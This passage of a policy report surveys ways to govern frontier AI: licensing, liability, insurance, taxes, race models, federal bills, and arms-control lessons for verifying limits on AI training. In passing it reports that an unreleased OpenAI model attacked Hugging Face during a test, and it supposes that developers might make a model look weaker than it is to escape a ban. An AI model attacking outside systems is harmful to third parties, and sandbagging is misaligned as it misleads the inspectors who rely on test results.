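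Examiners also need enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which assesses a plan from OpenAI, points out that the plan's approval rule would bind developers only as far as the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could keep up with new models. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

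A law must also specify what happens when the regulator is late. Under the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November 2026, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, or 60 with an extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but if the agency had too few examiners, models could be released before their review was finished.

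The United States tried an informal kind of licensing in June 2026, when the White House made OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that officials had no defined standard for a safe model. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a legal technology company sued over that month's export controls on Anthropic's models, and members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the controls' legal basis. A president could use such a power to punish a company he disliked, and this would be hard to prove without a written standard.

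Companies can also win over the people meant to check them. Hashim's newsletter warns that AI developers are hiring many of the outside experts best able to criticise them. Ball has joined OpenAI, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as the median professor in fields such as economics.

Another worry is that requiring approval protects established companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters like those of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself to operate. A newcomer may lack the lobbyists that a large company can use to win that approval. Most other proposals protect start-ups by exempting small developers, but the exemption would also cover a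 small company with a dangerous model.

### Liability and firms that cannot pay

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to prevent accidents without an official telling it how. This works well when the company can afford the damages. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could earn $10 billion from a step that had a 30 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage to others. It would expect to pay $15 billion in damages, so it would not take the step.

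In the original example, liability doesn't change the developer's incentives, because the developer already stood to lose everything it had and a court can't take more than that. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". It pays for a smaller share of the harm as the disaster gets larger.

As a remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could add punitive damages when a smaller accident might easily have been a catastrophe. If the $10 billion step also had a 50 percent chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind, adding $200 billion in punitive damages for that accident would raise the developer's expected payment by $100 billion, the full expected harm. But a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe. It would also have to contend with a 2003 Supreme Court ruling that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the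 compensation.

Victims need information to sue. OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but a less open company might never have done so. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would make developers liable for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Proving such a failure usually requires the company's internal records. Liability gives the company a reason to withhold those records, so it works better alongside a duty to report accidents.

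### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to carry insurance for harm they couldn't afford to pay for. Insurers charge more for greater risks, so a careless developer would pay a higher premium before anything went wrong.

However, insurance can make people less careful, as when someone with an insured bicycle stops locking it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, set safety conditions, refuse cover or pay for safety research. They have done so in some industries, but in others they have underpriced cover to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information.

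The price of insurance would hardly deter the developer in the example. At a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, $500 billion of cover would cost about $500 million, or a twentieth of the developer's gain. Nobody could sell cover for the full $100 trillion, since all the world's reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) together had about $700 billion of capital in 2025. Most of the benefit of insurance would have to come from inspections.

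Trout therefore recommends a rule that covers only catastrophes and encourages a few large developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. An accident at one developer would then cost the others money, giving each a reason to insist that its rivals take care. American nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which every operator contributes after a serious accident at any plant. But the American pool provides about $16 billion, while Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion.

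An insurer would need to see a developer's test results and security arrangements, though the public would not. The insurer would also have no history of AI catastrophes to use in calculating a price. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

### Taxes and smaller prizes

A tax avoids the problem of bankruptcy because the developer pays it before any disaster. In the example, the expected harm to everyone except the developer is $99 billion. A tax of that amount would turn the developer's $9 billion gain into a $90 billion loss, equal to the world's loss. But the government has to know how great the danger is to set the tax correctly. If the developer persuaded officials that the chance of disaster was only 0.005 percent, the tax would be about $5 billion and the developer would go ahead.

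A tax can also end a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier table of scores, racing earned each developer one more point than restraint, whatever the other did, so a tax of more than one point on racing would make restraint the better choice either way. Transferring 1.5 points from a developer that raced alone to its rival would also work. Racing alone would then earn 2.5 points instead of 4, and holding back alone would earn 2.5 instead of 1. A government could do something similar by requiring the winner to license its technology to competitors.

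Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much the prize for coming first might matter. In the scenario, three developers race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The developers would take 69 months at the speed best for all three together, which would reduce the chance to about 4 percent.

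Each developer in the model accepts a month's delay only if it sufficiently reduces the total hazard over the whole period. Waiting a month lowers the value of future profits by 0.25 percent, so a developer that counts only a third of the danger requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.0075. Competition to be first raises the required reduction to 0.083, so developers reject delays that would make everyone much safer.

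In Gan's model, removing the advantage of coming first would close more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the joint optimum if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap if that chance is 25 percent. Removing the advantage closes less of the gap if developers already have to count the whole danger. Averaging over the two orders in which these changes could be made gives 65 and 44 percent. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, so the results are better evidence that the advantage of coming first matters than of how dangerous AI is.

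Requiring safety work helps much less in the model. If every developer had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent, because each would gain as much as before from speeding up. Publishing every discovery about capabilities immediately would work far better, because openness would change the incentive to speed up if nobody could get ahead. But Gan acknowledges that real companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals would read what they did publish. A national tax has a similar weakness, since it would not reduce the prize for developers abroad.

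### Early warnings with automatic responses

Bank regulators faced a related problem in 2008, when many banks had taken similar risks that together endangered the whole financial system. The Basel III rules that followed require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. A bank that wants to grow quickly therefore has to pay for more protection against losses as it grows.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for the models that AI developers use internally. Developers and outside testers would alert a government clearinghouse to dangerous abilities, security failures and signs of losing control. The clearinghouse would pass each report to specialists with a response already agreed, such as cutting the model off from the network. Agreeing on the response in advance could help with the hysteresis trap described earlier, in which even a compelling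 warning doesn't lead rivals to act.

Mehta also proposes controls that tighten automatically as a model becomes more dangerous. One measure multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach, both scored from 0 to 1. A model with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1 would count for 8 percent of its computing power. If its developer connected it to more systems and its reach rose to 0.5, it would count for 40 percent and need stronger safeguards.

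Another measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave. An hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary customer access. A developer that wants looser controls would therefore benefit from giving testers more access. Safeguards would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were advancing unusually fast.

Developers would supply many of the figures, and the polluters that measured their own emissions showed how unreliable self-reported figures can be. No American agency has the legal power to demand these reports, so Mehta proposes a voluntary trial first. A new government can also change automatic rules. In 2023, the United States tightened its system for identifying financial companies that could endanger the economy, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change.

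The Trump administration has taken smaller steps. In July 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate one another.

### The federal proposals

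Six proposals show how far American politicians and companies are willing to go. None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who decides | What stops a model | Information it relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | An "imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | Audits by independent organisations; incident reports | Revised without its Republican co-author |
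| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Lack of approval before release | Tests by independent organisations | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Unacceptable danger | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developers' tests and incident reports; outside evaluators | Private draft, leaked in October |
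| Amodei's outline | Government, with independent testers | A failed safety test or threshold | Risk assessments; evaluators with employee-like access | Essay of 30 November |
| Casar–Sanders ban | Congress, by banning superintelligence outright | A system that meets the definition of superintelligence | Evidence of what the system can do | Announced in September |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act stronger than the FRONTIER Act or the MONITOR Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which would have covered the kind of unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November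 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version of the act would make companies disclose their use of AI to build better AI and submit it to audits. That would give officials information about this use of AI without limiting it.

Anthropic's bill also requires only reporting for many dangers. The government could block a model only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It apparently could not block a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon, or one that might cause $900 million of damage. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused harm on the scale the bill requires. The Commerce Department would therefore have to rely on predictions to win its case.

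Requiring a judge's approval makes the shutdown power harder to abuse. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought this might justify weakening the power if you don't trust the president to use it responsibly. thezvi quotes Bullock in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, but concludes that Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will fail to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, whereas the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promises to revise the part on state laws in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

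Small limits on a bill's scope can defeat its purpose. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems and fine companies $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not cover a similar attack, because this one began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

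Most of the proposals involve checking whether a model is safe, but don't limit how fast companies build the next one. The SAFE AI Act is an exception because it would let CAISI limit how quickly capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. If building the successor would otherwise take one month, a 90-day wait would stretch that to about four months, while nine months would become twelve. The rule would slow development most when progress was fastest, but it would not limit the size of each advance, and developers could keep using older models during the wait.

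Critics quoted by Common Dreams want more than Amodei's plan offers. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, says progress could still accelerate dramatically under it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could give companies an endorsement while they continue dangerous work. If they are right, more disclosure won't fix the problem, because the developers can't reliably tell either. Bullock liked the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did far less than it proposed.

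The ban on superintelligence proposed by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would apply without proof that a particular system was dangerous. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. But someone would have to decide which systems the ban covers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the sponsors' definition includes AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A developer close to that threshold would have good reason to make its model look weaker than it is, so inspectors would need to test the model themselves.

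A national ban could also push development abroad. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* raised this objection to an earlier Sanders bill, which would have stopped data centre construction, and called the bill's export controls a stopgap at best. Amodei rejects a ban partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The objection is weaker against a rule that delays a release by a few weeks than against a permanent ban, which a country might have to maintain for decades while others continued development.

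Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some sceptical Republicans might help.

Even a law that passed quickly might take effect too late. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The White House has asked frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026, but the September accord sets no penalty for companies that don't.

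## Agreements between rivals and the inspection they need

An American law can't stop a developer in another country. Governments that want to slow a dangerous technology everywhere have to agree with one another, and each will want to check that the others are keeping their promises. Information can do more inside such an agreement than outside it, because the members can agree on a penalty in advance, such as cutting off trade with any country that inspectors catch cheating. When a newspaper reveals that a company is taking a dangerous risk, its readers still have to find a way to make the company stop.

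### Bohr's open world

The debate about how much openness a treaty would need began before the first atomic bomb existed. In July 1944 Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had joined the British and American bomb project, wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He warned that the bomb would be a permanent threat to human security unless countries agreed in time to control it. To prevent a secret race, he said, each country would have to let the others see its research, large factories and military preparations. He thought governments would hardly consider this without a guarantee of security in return.

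Niels Bohr wanted the United States to approach its allies about the atomic bomb early, because a later offer might look like coercion. Roosevelt discussed the idea with him in August 1944. The following month, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

By 1950 talks at the United Nations had failed, and Bohr now put openness first, arguing that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". He said the countries that had pioneered the technology should offer to open up if others did the same. He thought even a refusal would help, because a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. The Korean War began 16 days after he signed the letter, and no government took up the idea.

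Bohr's plan could work in an assurance game, but it offers less to a government that wants the weapon whatever its rival does. Soviet spies had already obtained much of the information that Bohr hoped to share, and Soviet scientists used it to copy the American bomb. But this was not a fair test of mutual openness, because this spying gave the Americans no view of the Soviet programme in return.

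A better test came in the 1980s. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), credits the Soviet scientist Evgeny Velikhov with opening parts of his country's nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to foreigners between 1986 and 1989. For example, American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Von Hippel believes this openness helped end the nuclear arms race. But Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to end it, so the openness may have been partly a result of better relations.

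### Why inspectors alone would fail

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. They first tried to design a system of inspection. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, explains why they gave up on inspection as the main safeguard.

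The central problem was that a country making fuel for power stations does much of the same work as one making bombs, so inspectors would have to establish what the country meant to do with the material. The consultants cited an estimate that one uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual scientists as well as meters and accounts. The inspectors would also need to know as much about the technology as the people they were watching, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But few talented scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith.

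A country that feared its rival was cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, which would give the rival more reason for suspicion.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the world's uranium and thorium or control them through leases. If no country could legally run its own uranium mine, an inspector who found one would not have to guess what it was for. The authority would also do research so that it could attract good scientists and keep up with new methods.

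The plan depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Barnard and colleagues thought people might never learn to release energy on Earth by joining hydrogen nuclei, as the sun does. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later, but that weapon needed an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would still have covered it.

They still considered inspection a vital part of the system, but argued that a treaty should first make cheating easy to recognise. They also accepted that disclosing even the facts needed to discuss the plan might shorten another industrial country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

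### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he added automatic punishment for violations and promised that the United States would destroy its bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else would be able to build one. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Time magazine pointed out at the time that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse the punishment too.

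The two sides also disagreed about who should go first. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, describes an American plan to reduce the arsenal in stages, with each stage following a further step in international control. The Soviet Union wanted a ban before anything else. The American plan would have required Soviet leaders to let foreigners map their mines and factories while the United States still had bombs to use against them. If the ban had come first, the Americans would have given up their bombs in return for a promise they couldn't yet check.

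At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the proposals.

A better design might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for inspection, after a scientific adviser warned that seeming to oppose all verification made the country look weak. But the cables do not show that he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

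Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The first remark suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which no assurance about the Americans would have mattered. The second also fits an assurance game between rivals who barely trust each other.

### The ozone treaty and the climate treaty

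The Montreal Protocol, the most successful environmental treaty, began with a scientific warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, but other uses grew, and by 1987 production was back near its 1974 level.

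That year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the chip experiments with Dannenberg, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were crucial. A country outside the treaty could avoid the cost of the cuts but would lose access to more markets as more countries joined.

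Suppose a country gains 2 points by staying out of the treaty but loses a tenth of a point in trade for every member. It is better off staying out if the treaty has 10 members, because it loses only 1 point in trade, but better off joining if there are 30, because it would lose 3. The treaty thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country wants to join once it expects more than 20 others to do so. The protocol also came into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to go first alone.

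CFCs were an easier problem than most. A US government study in the 1980s estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States $3.6 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. Even if the country had made the cuts alone, it would have gained an estimated $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. Companies could develop substitutes, and from 1990 richer countries helped poorer ones pay for them. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and they have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty covers.

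The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. They analysed air samples, including some from South Korea and Japan, so they did not need permission to enter Chinese factories. China cracked down on illegal producers and the emissions soon fell.

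The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies much more on publicity. Each country sets its own target for greenhouse gases and reports its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. The compliance committee must work in a "non-punitive" way. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and it faced no penalty under the agreement for leaving.

The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every country kept its pledges, well above the Paris Agreement's goals. Forecasts were worse in 2015, so the agreement may have helped, though the falling price of solar power explains part of the improvement. Almost everything an economy does emits greenhouse gases, so both emissions cuts and trade penalties are far more expensive than they were for CFCs. The experiments on pledge and review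 described earlier suggest that publicity alone was unlikely to get countries to accept such costs.

### How much inspection a state can accept

Penalties deter cheating only if other countries can detect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states don't allow each other to inspect their weapons programmes, since most can be found. In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon, and another can offer it a reward not to.

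Let λ be the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, k the cost of that work, and G the amount by which having the weapon is better than getting caught. Let τ be the chance that the other side detects a year of unsuccessful cheating, and S the most it can offer as a reward. If we ignore the small discount for waiting a year, the state can have enough reason to keep its promise when

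(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose a year's secret work costs a state 2 points and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 100. Cheating then gains the state 8 points a year on average. If the reward for complying is worth 20 points, the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the work to deter cheating. If the reward is worth 10, the chance has to be at least 78 percent. If it is worth 7, even certain detection would not be enough.

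Inspection can raise the chance of detecting violations, but it may also reveal how to attack the country that allows it. Suppose a rival would trust a treaty only if it could make 12 surprise visits a year to military bases, but more than 8 visits would teach it enough to destroy them. No number of visits would then satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman believe this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare.

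One account of Iraq shows how damaging the fear of inspection can be. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections of the 1990s even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The obstruction left other countries unsure whether his weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

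Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement then limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered only activities that rivals could monitor without inspections. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground explosions.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons shows what can happen when states agree to a ban without a routine way to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people on a secret weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against biological attack.

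Even a detected breach may go unpunished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often avoids confronting cheats to protect negotiations, and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. This is a gap in Coe and Vaynman's model, where the deal ends as soon as one side detects cheating. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev had signed, but did not withdraw until 2019. A penalty that governments are reluctant to impose deters less than one that benefits them, such as a trade restriction that protects their own manufacturers.

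Inspection can also end when relations deteriorate. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

### Checking how a rival trains AI

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A thousand such chips would need about eight years, and 10,000 would need nine or ten months. A government that knows where all the large groups of chips are can therefore be fairly confident that nobody is secretly training a model with that much computation.

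*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training in this way and track chips to verify compliance. People could keep using today's AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines the tools for such an agreement, including chip tracking, export controls and inspections. It covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could break the rules with ordinary consumer chips.

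A limit on training becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train models with less computation. If new methods cut the computation needed for a given model to a ninth, the 10,000 chips could train it in about a month. For this reason, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments might also verify limits on research. He lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants, ordinary spying and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and he warns that others may be undesirable. Research is much harder to watch than a data centre because a small team can test some ideas on a few chips and others on a whiteboard.

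Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one approach, in which chips keep logs of their work and inspectors check a random sample. If a company secretly used 5 percent of its chips for a banned project, a check of 100 random chips would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it used only 0.1 percent, the chance would be under 10 percent. The company would have to fake the logs to hide the larger project, so inspectors need a way to tell whether logs are genuine.

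They could do this by repeating some of the recorded work on another computer and comparing the results. But that computer might need a copy of the company's model and methods, which a rival would like to steal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses using a neutral group of computers that both sides trust, and concludes that this kind of checking still needs research. Strong physical security for the hardware could take several years. The same survey covers proposals for training runs that start only when every party has approved them with a digital signature.

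Rivals have difficulty trusting a shared chip when each suspects the other of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't rely on one. The method would record a fingerprint, a short code computed from the data, for everything that enters or leaves a group of computers. A developer could not later change its account of the data without producing a different fingerprint. This would give inspectors evidence of what the computers did, but they would still have to work out whether that activity broke any rule.

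That last step is harder for AI than for uranium, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or help design a drug. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is used throughout both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely at many sites that also hold other secrets. AI fits this description closely enough that general inspection is unlikely soon. But a rule about the size of training runs is easier to check than one about their purpose, just as a ban on private uranium mines was easier to check than a ban on bombs.

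These technical difficulties are a reason to begin the work early. The models of technology races showed that rivals may find it safer never to stop if they can't quickly detect a secret restart.

### Proposals to pace AI

Many people at the leading companies accept this argument. The July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to prepare the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask it to begin slowing down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text and an early count of signatures from three companies.

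| Company | Signatures | Share of staff listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These were small minorities, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted stronger domestic disclosure rules first, but wrote that "transparency alone won't solve an international race". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, complained that the petition understated the danger. So many senior people probably signed because its wording was mild.

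The sponsors of the main disclosure laws, three state laws on frontier AI, take a similar view. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), they describe coordinated pacing as probably the only mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe.

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan, giving outside evaluators access, without waiting for its rivals. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

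Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, explains that the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception, so Amodei saw less to learn from studying them. Musk suggested that competitors examine each other's models before release, and Hassabis wanted an industry-wide body to test them. Under either arrangement, a company could see that its rivals were being careful, but examiners from a competitor would also learn the secrets of the company they inspected.

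OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability need a measure that every developer accepts. According to The Next Web, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. If a model gave the two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities would be 1/4, and the model's perplexity would be 4.

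Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures in December and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text.

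Kaplan's objections are reasons not to rely on this measure alone. Inspectors could also consider computing power and test what models can do, although each extra test would give developers more to dispute.

### When a pause might be illegal

The Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade, may prevent American companies from agreeing on a pause even if they all want one. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as this kind of agreement.

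Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, calling it an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost would have to pay three times the damage, so an unlawful pause that cost customers $10 billion could cost the company $30 billion. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government had promised not to.

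Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one company's model fails a safety test, other companies stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to stopping.

| Form of the pause | Assurance for rivals | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Little | Low |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor | Some | Moderate |
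| The companies sign an agreement with one another | Most | High |

Features such as verification and penalties would let companies trust a pause, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause would also need rules about what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and putting all these terms in a contract would make a company easier to prosecute.

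Congress could solve the antitrust problem by requiring companies to stop at a certain level of danger, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Federal agencies could also publish guidance on safety agreements, and they have opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use safety as a cover for keeping prices high or shutting out newcomers.

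### The case against global control

Some critics think worldwide control would be a mistake even if governments could achieve it. Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, argues that countries will never value the same risk equally. Warming may improve farming in parts of Russia and Canada, for example, and some countries expect large military or commercial gains from AI. A single institution may also settle on a mistaken view and silence people who disagree. Voters can remove a national government but would have little control over a global one, which modern technology could make very powerful.

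Lerner also thinks separate efforts make us safer. If ten teams work independently on a problem and each has a 10 percent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. This is a good argument for having many groups look for ways to make AI safe, but when the teams are building something dangerous, the same calculation is an argument for control, as the earlier example of the ten attackers showed.

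Lerner also thought nobody could police AI experiments because individuals could run them cheaply and in secret. That objection is weaker now because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find, but it will become stronger again if training becomes cheap.

His warning about unaccountable power deserves more weight, because an authority that could enter any building with a computer would be dangerous in itself. But a treaty that covers only the largest data centres requires much weaker inspection powers, and the governments that sign it can still answer to their own voters.

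### Starting with part of an agreement

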